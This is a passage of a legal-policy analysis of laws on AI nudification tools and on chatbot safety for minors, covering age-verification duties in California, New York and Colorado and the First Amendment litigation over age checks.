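The EU ban is less exposed to such challenges, because European courts weigh free expression against privacy and have no equivalent of strict scrutiny. An amendment in force since July added the ban to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, according to the National Law Review, and companies that breach that list can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the ban. Making sexual images of children was already illegal, and she thinks that enforcing existing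 duties against X would do more than adding a new one. Her argument is persuasive for X, which the Digital Services Act already covers, but less so for a small undressing app that hosts no posts, because that Act's duties on the largest platforms do not apply to it.

### Downloaded models and foreign sites

A duty on the tool works best when one company runs the model on its own servers. xAI could change Grok for all its users at once, but nobody can do that to Stable Diffusion because each copy runs on its owner's computer without needing the developer's permission. Holding developers responsible for what users did with a downloaded model would make it risky to release any capable image generator openly, even though many people use them to illustrate books or edit photographs. If the law excused developers, it would miss users like the one described in Anderegg's indictment. Britain avoids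 this dilemma by making it an offence for an individual to possess a specialised abuse generator, but the police must still find the offender. Investigators found Anderegg because of a message on Instagram, so much of the detection still depends on the older duties on hosts. American platforms must report abuse images that they discover, but the law does not require them to look.

Bans are also hard to enforce against companies abroad. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites, some of whom he could not identify. Itai Tech, the nudification company that Ofcom fined, blocked British users. Blocking works for an age-check law, which protects a site's visitors, but it does not protect a British woman whose photograph somebody uploads from another country. X's promise to block such images wherever they are illegal would not protect her either. To protect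 her, a regulator has to stop the site from making the picture anywhere, which requires pressure on the companies the site depends on, such as app stores, payment firms, advertisers and the registry that controls its web address.

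## State chatbot laws and the duty to find out a user's age

Minnesota and the EU have regulated which images software may make, and several American states have regulated how a chatbot may behave towards a child. The chatbot rules do little unless the company knows which of its users are children. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in which 72 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion and 52 per cent did so at least a few times a month.

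By July 2026, twelve states had passed consumer chatbot safety laws, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Many are modest. New York's first, from 2025, requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The table compares California's first law, SB 243, with three stricter laws from 2026.

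| | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | New York S9051B | Colorado HB 26-1263 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | October 2025 | September 10, 2026 | October 28, 2026 | May 29, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027; most duties from July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Which systems | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | The same | Almost any conversational generative AI | Public AI services that mainly simulate conversation |
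| Finding out age | No duty | Determine it, or protect everyone | Check it, or offer nobody the barred features | Estimate it |
| Sexual content barred for minors | Explicit images; urging the minor to have sex | Obscene matter; simulated romance | Anything that describes explicit sexual conduct | Explicit sexual conduct |
| Enforcement | Suits by injured people | Public prosecutors; suits by harmed children | Attorney general | State consumer-protection act |

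### Why the one-third test does not fit

Texas's H.B. 1181 and most other state pornography laws cover a website once more than a third of its material is harmful to minors. A pornography site has a catalogue to count, but a chatbot writes each answer on request and usually shows it to one person, so only the company could count its answers. It is also unclear whether a private answer qualifies as material published on a website.

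A general-purpose chatbot would fall far below the one-third threshold, even on a high estimate of its sexual content. If one answer in 200 were sexual, a service that gave a billion answers a day would produce five million sexual ones, but the proportion would still have to rise about 67-fold to reach a third. Twitter and Reddit would have fallen outside Britain's 2017 law for the same reason. An app that offered only erotic role play might cross the threshold if a court agreed to count its conversations.

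No state appears to have used one of these laws against a general-purpose chatbot. The suits by Texas and Florida were against pornography sites. South Dakota's law, which has no threshold, would be the easiest to use this way, especially against a chatbot with an official adult setting.

The chatbot laws instead apply based on what a system can do. SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. It does not require proof that most users treat the system as a friend or that its maker wanted them to. Eichen and Leong, lawyers at the firm ZwillGen, therefore expect in *Adam's Law* (2026) that the law will cover some general-purpose chatbots. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service,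 productivity or research, video-game characters that cannot discuss sex or mental health, and some smart speakers.

Eichen and Leong take the phrase about multiple interactions to mean that the chatbot must be able to recall a user's earlier conversations. On that reading, a company could argue that a chatbot without memory is not a companion, even if a teenager talks to it for six hours at a stretch.

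That argument is harder to make under New York's law, which covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses" (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026). A customer-service or research tool is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics, so a coding assistant that will also discuss a break-up is covered. Colorado's law applies to publicly accessible AI that "primarily simulates human conversation". A company could argue that this doesn't describe a tool people mostly use to draft documents, but the law firm Seyfarth thinks the law is aimed at general-purpose consumer chatbots.

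A short exemption can free a major product from all of these duties. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for NPR that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

### Rewarding a company for not looking

SB 243 required operators to tell minors that the chatbot was AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing explicit images or directly telling the minor to have sex. These duties applied only to "a user that the operator knows is a minor".

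This knowledge trigger dates from 1998. The spending package that contained COPA also contained the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which limits the data that websites may collect from children under 13. Sites aimed at children must always comply, while others must comply only if they have actual knowledge that a user is under 13. Many services responded by asking for a birth date, turning away users who said they were under 13, and accepting the other answers without checking them.

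The trigger has the same effect on chatbots. Suppose two companies each run a companion app with 10,000 users under 18 in California. One estimates users' ages, identifies 9,000 of the minors and so owes them all three duties. The other never asks users' ages, so it owes its minors none of these duties. If a software fault switched off the first company's break reminders and all 9,000 minors could show an injury, SB 243's minimum damages of $1,000 per violation would total $9 million.

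The trigger still has advantages. A company with no reason to check users' ages has no reason to collect images of their faces or driving licences, which matters after the IDScan breach, and adults don't have to prove anything. But the trigger gives the least protection to children who use the most careless services.

In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which was stricter than SB 243 and would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. In his veto message, reprinted in a California Legislature analysis, he called such interactions "abhorrent" but objected that the bill might "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for the young. He promised to work on another bill the next year, which led to Adam's Law.

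### Find out, or treat everyone as a child

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents' suit against OpenAI is still the best-known case over ChatGPT and suicide. GovBuddy, a legislative tracking service, provides the full text in *SB 1119* (2026). An operator must either determine each user's age or give every user, including adults, most of the protections that the law requires for children. A company therefore can no longer reduce its duties by not knowing its users' ages.

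An operator can avoid asking users for proof of age by applying the child protections to everyone, but few large companies will want to. By default, a child's sessions end after an hour, and the child can chat for no more than two hours a day. Push notifications are off, and the chatbot cannot carry what it learned in one conversation into later ones. Only a parent can change these settings. An operator that applies them to everyone may relax them for an adult only if it has "actual knowledge the user is not a child". If an adult wanted to chat for more than two hours a day, she would therefore have to show that she is an adult, and the company would have to check her age. The option suits a small service whose users make short visits.

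An operator can also exclude children. It must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and audits. The law thus makes it easier to turn teenagers away than to serve them with those safeguards, which is odd given Newsom's reason for the 2025 veto.

New York's law reaches a similar position, though its wording is more confusing. It defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows is a minor, which resembles the trigger in SB 243. But an operator may provide the barred features only if the user is not a covered minor *and* the operator has used an approved method to establish that. A company that never checks ages therefore may not provide those features to anyone. The knowledge requirement protects only a company that has checked properly and still mistaken a minor for an adult. Yanes slightly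 overstates the law in writing that companies must verify users' ages from January 1, because a company that gave nobody the barred features would not have to.

Colorado has kept the rule that duties to minors begin once the operator "knows" that a user is one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) also requires operators to use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate the age of account holders and other users. It is unclear whether a company knows that a user is a minor when its software estimates an age of 17.6 years, with an error of three years either way. Unlike the other two states, Colorado does not exempt a company from the age check if it gives every user the protections for minors.

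Adam's Law leaves a six-month gap in California's rules for minors. It repeals SB 243's three duties to minors, and because the repeal has no delayed date, it takes effect with the law on January 1, 2027. Most of the replacements begin on July 1. Until then, operators will have to determine users' ages, but the provisions on how to treat those they identify as minors will not yet apply. The duty to have a suicide protocol for all users continues throughout. Legislators probably did not intend the gap, and OpenAI and its competitors are unlikely to drop their safeguards for six months, but a careless operator could.

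### What the phone reports

Apps will mostly determine a user's age by reading an age signal from the phone. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025 as AB 1043, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It was amended on the day Newsom signed Adam's Law (the amended text is in GovBuddy's *AB 1856*, 2026). The phone reports one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When a user downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the bracket, and then "shall be deemed to have actual knowledge" of the user's age range, even if it wilfully disregards the signal.

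That rule would have fixed much of SB 243 on its own, because an app company cannot claim it doesn't know a user's age bracket when every phone supplies it. The company is also treated as knowing the bracket on its website if the user logs in there from the same device. For devices set up before 2027, operating system providers have until July 2027 to offer a way to enter an age.

The person who enters the age is supposed to be an adult or the user's parent, but the Act does not require anyone to check. A developer that relies in good faith on a false age is not liable for the error.

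A website visited through a browser may get no signal. Adam's Law then makes the operator follow a 2024 California social media law, which requires it to have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". Eichen and Leong report that the attorney general's proposed rules under that law allow face estimates, government identification and cryptographic proofs, but reject a user's own statement of age. A teenager can therefore rely on a birth date typed into the phone when using the ChatGPT app, but might have to show his face when using a browser. Children who want to get past the check will presumably use the app.

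The signal also leaves companies with an incentive, though a smaller one, not to look into users' ages. If a developer has "clear and convincing" internal information that a user's age differs from the signal, it must go by that information. A company that studies its users may come across such evidence, for instance when a parent has described the child in the account settings, while a company that keeps no such records can rely on the phone's signal. It is harder to say whether OpenAI's age predictions, which are guesses based on users' habits, are clear and convincing.

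The signal will probably not be enough in New York, where an adult who would be cleared automatically in California could be asked for a selfie. Until the attorney general's rules are in force, an operator there may rely on a user's own declaration of age only if he says he is a minor. Operators must offer more than one method of proving adulthood, including one that does not rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the evidence immediately after the check.

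The digital-rights group EFF opposes even California's lighter method. It welcomed the removal of broader language from the 2026 amendment but still considers the underlying Act unconstitutional.

### What a chatbot may not do with a minor

Adam's Law lists fourteen chatbot behaviours that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent with children. Some involve dangerous content, such as encouraging self-harm or eating disorders, but most concern the child's relationship with the chatbot. These include claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest in the child, discouraging breaks, asking for gifts to keep the relationship going, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and using praise that is "disproportionate to the context". An exception allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

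New York's law has twelve categories of barred feature, which are worded much more broadly. They cover any output that contains flattery, however mild, is framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions", or suggests that the chatbot is a human character, real or fictional. Read literally, the law bars a chatbot from telling a 17-year-old that it prefers her second draft, or from playing Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The attorney general can write rules to narrow the law, but it takes effect on January 1 whether or not they are ready.

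The two states also treat memory differently, and New York's rule may cause harm. It bars chatbots from using anything a minor revealed about their health or well-being more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The rule is meant to stop companies from exploiting children's confidences. But if a boy described a suicide plan on Monday night, the chatbot could not legally take it into account when he returned on Tuesday night. California avoids this problem because its definition of persistent memory excludes information necessary for a child's safety.

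Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, called New York's law the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country. His group has an interest in that judgment because it worked on the bill with state senator Kristen Gonzalez and the attorney general's office, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. New York's list restricts conversations more broadly than California's, but California also requires companies to assess the risks before they release a new chatbot. From 2029, companies there must also have an outside auditor examine their compliance, though those with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. That exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps.

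The laws treat sexual content unevenly. SB 243 covered only images and direct encouragement, so a written sexual story for a fourteen-year-old did not break it. Adam's Law bars "obscene matter", but it uses the California penal code's definition of obscenity for adults rather than the code's separate definition of matter harmful to minors. A chatbot that plays a minor's lover would be simulating romantic interest, which Adam's Law forbids. A story about two other characters that is explicit but not obscene by adult standards could still fall outside what the law bars.

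New York's law does cover the story, since it bars outputs that "describe" sexually explicit conduct. But it takes its definition of "sexually explicit conduct" from a federal statute on child abuse images. That definition depends partly on what a viewer can see, so a court would have to adapt it to prose. The provision also lacks the *Miller* test's exception for work with serious literary or scientific value. It extends to output that would "facilitate" such conduct, which a cautious company might take to include frank advice on contraception. Opponents of the 1996 indecency ban had the same worry about safe-sex advice.

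Colorado's list is shorter. Operators must take technically feasible measures against explicit sexual conduct, intimate fakes and statements that simulate emotional dependence, and may not give minors points or rewards for using the chatbot more. The attorney general's office published draft rules in August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). They treat a continuous interaction as one that can run across several threads or chatbot profiles, so a company could not restart the clock on its reminders whenever a child opened a new chat. (The draft also sorts users into age groups, one for people under 25 and another for people over 25, with no place for anyone who is exactly 25.)

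### Who can take a company to court

New York relies on its attorney general to enforce its law. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, damages, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law does not define what counts as a single violation. If every flattering sentence counted as one, a chatbot's operator could face millions of dollars in penalties after a single afternoon of conversations, so the total depends heavily on how the attorney general counts violations.

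Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue for damages, but they are not guaranteed the $1,000 minimum that SB 243 provides. A claim for emotional harm requires serious distress, and a claim for financial harm must exceed $1,000.

Private plaintiffs can sue over failures in the safeguards for children, but not over a failure to check ages. Most of the safeguards bind only operators that allow children, so a family whose child got into an app that officially excluded minors might have no claim under this law and would have to leave the case to a prosecutor. The parents could still bring a design-defect claim like Megan Garcia's, because the law leaves other remedies intact.

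When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a chatbot's operator must either notify a linked parent or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. CalMatters, a news organisation that covers the state capitol, reports that operators will have to alert parents, but the text gives them this choice. An operator that learns a child has seriously harmed himself because of conversations with the chatbot must notify a parent where practicable and keep the records for at least three years.

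Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, thinks legislators are repeating mistakes made with social media. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose 2026) opposes age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans, and recommends parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards instead. Much of Adam's Law consists of parental controls, so she and its sponsors agree more than her tone suggests. Her criticism is stronger against the law's time limit. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, a 17-year-old whose account isn't linked to a parent can use it for only two hours a day, including for homework.

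### Congress

Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. Companies would much prefer one national rule, but Congress has not passed one. The strictest proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on October 28, 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors nationwide, require chatbot companies to verify the age of every account holder, and make it a crime to offer chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors. It defines a companion by what the system is designed to encourage rather than what it can do, so a general-purpose chatbot could escape this definition more easily than California's. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Blake Moore introduced a House version, which had not passed by June 2026, according to Tech Times.

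Milder bills followed. In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The next month, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed parental safeguards and a ban on romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). In early August, a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some of which cover chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that these proposals conflict with a package the House had already passed, which several senators called "toothless".

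The other federal question is whether Congress will override, or pre-empt, the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and advisers to draft a pre-emption bill. The order exempted otherwise lawful state child-safety laws from the bill but not from the lawsuits, so the exemption does not protect California's and New York's laws from a court challenge. It is also unclear how much of these laws counts as child safety. Checking every adult's age probably would, because the purpose is to identify children, but Colorado's law also requires disclosures and suicide protocols that protect users of any age.

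### What the companies chose

Character Technologies decided to end open-ended chat for minors before any state required it to identify them. On October 29, 2025, the day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, the company announced that users under 18 would lose this access by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and lower the limit over time. It said it would identify minors with its own age model and outside services such as Persona, and would offer teenagers other features, such as making videos and stories. The company was also defending *Garcia* and several similar suits, which gave it at least as strong a reason to act as the bill did.

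Under Adam's Law, a company that makes that choice has few duties left beyond checking ages and explaining how it checks them. The quality of the check then matters most, because a fifteen-year-old who passes as an adult gets the version for adults, with no time limit and no linked parent.

OpenAI continued to let teenagers use ChatGPT, but for a while it also planned to offer sexual content to adults. On October 14, 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December, once the company had better age checks. The release slipped into 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. An adult setting would have made mistakes in the company's age prediction more serious, because a teenager wrongly classed as an adult would have gained access to sexual material that the company deliberately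 offered.

OpenAI supported Adam's Law, telling CalMatters that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". Its support is unsurprising, since the company already had parental controls, a version for teenagers and a way of estimating age. According to a July analysis by the California State Assembly, a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and another group argued that its costs would fall disproportionately on startups.

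## Whether age checks for chatbots would survive in court

New chatbot laws in California, New York and Colorado take effect on January 1, 2027, and all three will push companies to find out the ages of adults as well as children. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld an age check for material that minors have no right to see. But minors have a right to read most of what a chatbot writes, such as an explanation of photosynthesis. An age check on the whole service therefore burdens speech that everyone may receive.

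Judges have considered similar checks for app stores and social media, and they disagree about them.

### Two readings of *Paxton*

Justice Thomas applied intermediate scrutiny because the Texas law targeted speech that the First Amendment does not protect for minors, so its burden on adults was incidental. Clay Calvert (2025), in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, an AEI article, argues that this situation is rare because the same material has to be lawful for adults and unlawful for minors, and most of a social media feed is lawful for both.

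The EFF reaches the same conclusion by going through the opinion passage by passage. Thomas wrote that states may use "the ordinary and appropriate means" of enforcing a ban, but he was referring to the ban on showing minors sexual material. He also kept strict scrutiny for laws that directly target fully protected speech. The EFF found only one sentence about adults' rights that isn't limited to sexual material. In it, Thomas wrote that the law "simply requires them to verify their age", but the surrounding sentences all concern sexual material.

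Calvert and the EFF both opposed the Texas law at issue in *Paxton*, so they have reason to want the ruling read narrowly. Josh Blackman, a law professor in Houston, read it much the same way. He told The Washington Times (2025) that the ruling was "grounded pretty closely" in protecting children from pornography, and that a Texas law on social media went far beyond that.

Joel Thayer (2026) argues for a broad reading in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, an article for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump. He reads the same phrase, "ordinary and appropriate means", as a general principle that if a state may restrict a product in a shop, it may restrict the digital version too. Thomas's examples of undisputed age checks included voter registration, marriage and handgun licences, none of which involves obscenity. Thayer suggests that for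 chatbots, the state could rely on its power to protect children from unfair or deceptive business practices. He also compares a chatbot to a swimming pool, which the law may require an owner to fence because it attracts children, with an account and age check serving as the fence.

Thayer admits that legislators would first have to identify the traditional power they were using, and that courts have yet to work out what the phrase covers. A power to stop deception, for example, supports a rule that a chatbot may not tell a child it is human, but it is much harder to see how it supports asking an adult for identification before she gets help with her tax return. In the 2011 video-game case, the Supreme Court held that protecting children does not give a state a "free-floating power to restrict the ideas" they encounter.

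Thayer also argues that a chatbot is no more a "modern public square" than a child's diary is, and so deserves less protection than social media. But a court would surely strike down a law requiring proof of age to write in a diary, so the comparison does not help his case.

There is a better argument for age checks that does not depend on *Paxton*. A law that required an age check for every chatbot, whatever its subject, would arguably not be based on content, and courts normally apply intermediate scrutiny to such laws. So even if Calvert and the EFF are right about *Paxton*, a state may still be able to have its law reviewed under intermediate scrutiny.

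### The Texas app-store law

Texas's App Store Accountability Act requires app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys something inside one. The consent rule has exceptions for emergency services and some college-admission tests, but not for chatbots. A minor in Texas therefore needs a parent's consent to download a chatbot's app, though not to use the same chatbot in a browser.

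A federal judge in Texas applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law on December 23, 2025, in two cases, one brought by Students Engaged in Advancing Texas and the other by a technology trade association. The student group's *Application to Vacate Stay of PI* (2026) lists both cases. The Fifth Circuit lifted the block without explanation in late May 2026, then gave its reasons on June 4 in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026).

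The judges reasoned that the law regulates, at most, commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes a transaction. An app store is a catalogue of things to download, and even a free app has a price, they wrote, because users pay with their data and accept terms of service that may waive their right to sue. Restrictions on commercial speech get intermediate scrutiny, so Texas had to show only a "reasonable fit" between its rules and its aim of helping parents supervise downloads. The judges thought Texas had probably done so.

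The judges cited *Paxton* for the wording of the intermediate test and for the point that a state need not solve a whole problem at once. They did not cite it as the reason to apply that test, so the order does not endorse Thayer's reading. One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, agreed only with the result.

Eric Goldman, in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, objects that many apps come from churches, schools or governments, and that plenty collect no data. The check also happens before the user has seen any listing. These are good objections. In addition, if handing over data makes a download commercial, then opening an account with an online newspaper is commercial too, and rules for almost any website could be judged under the gentler test. For a chatbot, the data argument fits the sign-up page and the offer of a paid subscription, but not the conversation that follows,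 in which the chatbot is usually not selling anything.

The Fifth Circuit had the dangers of chatbots in mind. In a footnote on the need to protect children, it quoted a brief alleging that chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves, often in apps that app stores presented as safe for young teenagers.

The June 4 order found that Texas would probably win and let it enforce the law during the appeal, but did not rule on the merits. The students asked the Supreme Court to restore the block, and on July 6 the Court refused (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). The law stays in force while the litigation continues (Cobler and Nguyen, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, 2026). The appeal was still pending that month, when the American Civil Liberties Union filed its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

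A refusal like this reveals little about what the justices think of a law. In 2025 the Court also declined to block a Mississippi law on minors' use of social media. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that decision but wrote that enforcing the law would probably violate the First Amendment.

On July 24, a different panel of the same appeals court ruled on another Texas law. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, Judge Dana Douglas (2026) held that *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* defeated a challenge to the law's age check. But that check applies only to services where more than a third of the material is obscene or harmful to minors, so the facts were nearly the same as in *Free Speech Coalition*.

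The other half of Douglas's ruling could matter more for chatbots. The law also required social media companies to keep known minors from seeing posts that promote suicide, eating disorders, drug abuse and other harms. She held that Section 230 overrides this duty, so she did not decide whether it violates the First Amendment. A chatbot company probably could not use the Section 230 defence for text its own model generated. Texas might therefore be able to impose a filtering duty on ChatGPT that it cannot impose on Instagram, unless the First Amendment forbids it.

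### Ohio and the other social media laws

The most important final ruling in a state's favor came on June 18, 2026, from the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. It concerned an Ohio law that requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before anyone under 16 opens an account. A trial judge had permanently blocked the law at the request of NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X. The appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

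In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, Judge Eric Clay (2026) thought the law was based on content because it exempts comment sections on established news sites and lets courts consider a site's subject matter in deciding whether children are likely to use it. He therefore applied strict scrutiny and, unusually, found that the law survived. He reasoned that the harm came from children's unsupervised use of social media rather than from particular ideas, so involving a parent was itself a remedy. Judge Alice Batchelder did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, because she thought NetChoice had not made the showing required to challenge a whole law. Judge Kevin Ritz, dissenting, agreed that strict scrutiny applied but would have struck the law down.

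Ritz had the stronger argument about tailoring. If the danger is heavy use, requiring a parent to consent once does little about it, because the child may then scroll all night. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, adds that the 2011 video-game case required a direct causal link between the speech and the harm, whereas Clay accepted a "potentially significant connection". Clay argued, correctly, that Ohio's evidence was better than California's had been in 2011. It included a study of Facebook's gradual rollout across American colleges, which found that depression rose by 9 per cent over its earlier level.

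The ruling is weak support for age checks because the Ohio law may not require them. The state's lawyer called it a "self-reporting statute" and said that companies need not verify the age of a child who lies. NetChoice says the law makes all Ohioans hand over sensitive personal data to speak online, which seems to conflict with the state's position. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reports that NetChoice told the court in October 2026 that the law restricts "massive quantities" of protected speech, in a filing that previewed its petition to the Supreme Court.

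The table shows how final each of the main rulings is. A final ruling ends the case in that court, though the loser may appeal.

| Law | Ruling | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas: age checks and parental consent for social media | Trial court, March 2025 | Final | Blocked |
| Florida: no social media accounts for under-14s | Eleventh Circuit, November 2025 | Interim | Enforceable during the appeal |
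| Louisiana: age checks and parental consent for social media | Trial court, December 2025 | Final | Blocked |
| Virginia: one hour a day of social media for under-16s | Trial court, February 2026 | Interim | Blocked; the state appealed |
| Texas: age checks and parental consent in app stores | Fifth Circuit, June 2026 | Interim | Enforceable during the appeal |
| Ohio: parental consent for social media | Sixth Circuit, June 2026 | Final | Upheld |

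The Arkansas judge ruled three months before *Paxton*. The judges in Louisiana and Virginia knew about *Paxton* and still applied strict scrutiny, which is good evidence for the narrow reading, although trial judges do not bind other courts. The Eleventh Circuit used intermediate scrutiny in the Florida case. In *Netchoice stories* (Masnick and Gellis 2026), Mike Masnick blames *Paxton* for the Ohio result and calls age checks a spreading "virus". More courts are allowing such laws, as he says, but Clay applied the strict scrutiny that Thomas had avoided, so the Ohio law would probably have survived before him without *Paxton*.

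### Why it is harder to attack a whole law

Many of these cases were facial challenges, in which, as in *Paxton*, the challenger must show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Courts often skipped that comparison until *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on how platforms moderate posts. The parties had argued mostly about feeds such as Facebook's, and the Supreme Court sent both cases back because nobody had worked out how the laws affected direct messages, online marketplaces, payment services and other services.

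A challenger must now list everything a law covers, decide which applications are unconstitutional, and weigh those against the constitutional ones. Batchelder ruled against NetChoice on this ground. After *Moody*, the trial judge had asked whether the parties wanted to add evidence, and NetChoice had answered that the record was sufficient.

The Ninth Circuit raised a similar problem in March 2026, in the case over California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. That law lets a company either estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, much as Adam's Law does. The court wrote that looking only at the law's effect on social media companies, and not at its other applications, made the challenge seem limited to those companies.

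Ritz offered a way around *Moody* for laws that put the same burden on every service they cover, since a court can judge that burden once without studying each service. This would help opponents of a uniform age check for chatbots, but it would help less against a law like California's or New York's, which combines age checks with rules on memory, flattery, notifications and self-harm.

Chatbot companies may also have trouble finding a plaintiff who can assert children's rights. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' right to read a chatbot's answers. Clay and Batchelder did not let NetChoice assert minors' rights, because companies that profit from children's attention have interests opposed to the children's. Batchelder pointed out that students in Texas had sued for themselves, but five weeks later Douglas held that those students could not challenge most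 of the law because its duties fell on the platforms. If a court adopted both rules, the companies could not assert children's rights, and the children often could not either.

A successful suit also protects fewer people than it used to. Relying on a 2025 Supreme Court decision about nationwide court orders, the Fifth Circuit wrote that a judge could at most have protected the student plaintiffs and identified members of the trade association. A small chatbot company outside the association would still have to obey the Texas law.

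Goldman expects companies to comply rather than break a law to find out whether it is valid. He notes that Apple and Google, which had not sued, complied as soon as the Fifth Circuit lifted the block, and he sees zero chance that they will dismantle their systems if Texas loses. He overstates the legal obstacle, since a company can challenge a law's application to its own product before anyone enforces it. The trade associations made claims of that kind in the case Douglas decided. But he is probably right about what companies do, and OpenAI, which supported Adam's Law and already predicts its users' ages, has little reason to sue.

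### What has reached the courts so far

NetChoice filed two suits in November 2026, but neither concerns a chatbot law. One challenges New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts algorithm-driven feeds for minors (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). The other challenges Vermont's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027. NetChoice complains that the Vermont law requires "proportionate age assurance" without clearly defining it or protecting a company that picks the wrong method (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). It could make the same complaint about Colorado's chatbot law, which refers to "commercially reasonable" methods.

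Any lawsuit over the age checks in the new chatbot laws has attracted little notice. The closest suit is xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, which concerns images of real people rather than users' ages.

### Three invented laws

Suppose that three states pass short laws, each requiring proof that a user is 18 at a different point:

- State A requires it before a chatbot produces sexual material that is harmful to minors.
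- State B requires it before a chatbot simulates romance, claims to have feelings, remembers earlier conversations or sends notifications.
- State C requires it before anyone uses a chatbot at all.

**State A** would probably win. Minors have no right to the material, so *Paxton* applies even on the narrow reading. State A's law is also easier to defend than Texas's in one way, because it would require an age check only after a user asked for something sexual. It therefore avoids the question Thomas left open, whether a state may make a site check people who came only for its other material.

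A court could still strike down the law because of its wording. If State A copied New York and covered any output that describes explicit sexual conduct, with no exception for serious literary or scientific value, it would restrict novels and sex education that a 17-year-old may legally read. *Paxton* would not cover that restriction. The *Miller* test also considers a work "as a whole", and it is unclear whether the work would be one answer or an entire three-week conversation. A company could sue over its own borderline cases, but these would probably not be enough to strike down the law.

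The outcome for **State B** is harder to predict because its four features differ in kind. A court can tell whether a chatbot sends notifications or keeps a memory without reading what it writes, so the rules on those features look content-neutral. They would probably get intermediate scrutiny and have a good chance of passing it. But whether a chatbot is simulating romance depends entirely on its words. Minors may read love stories, and no court has put romance in the same category as obscenity, so a judge who treated the output as speech would probably apply strict scrutiny to the romance rule.

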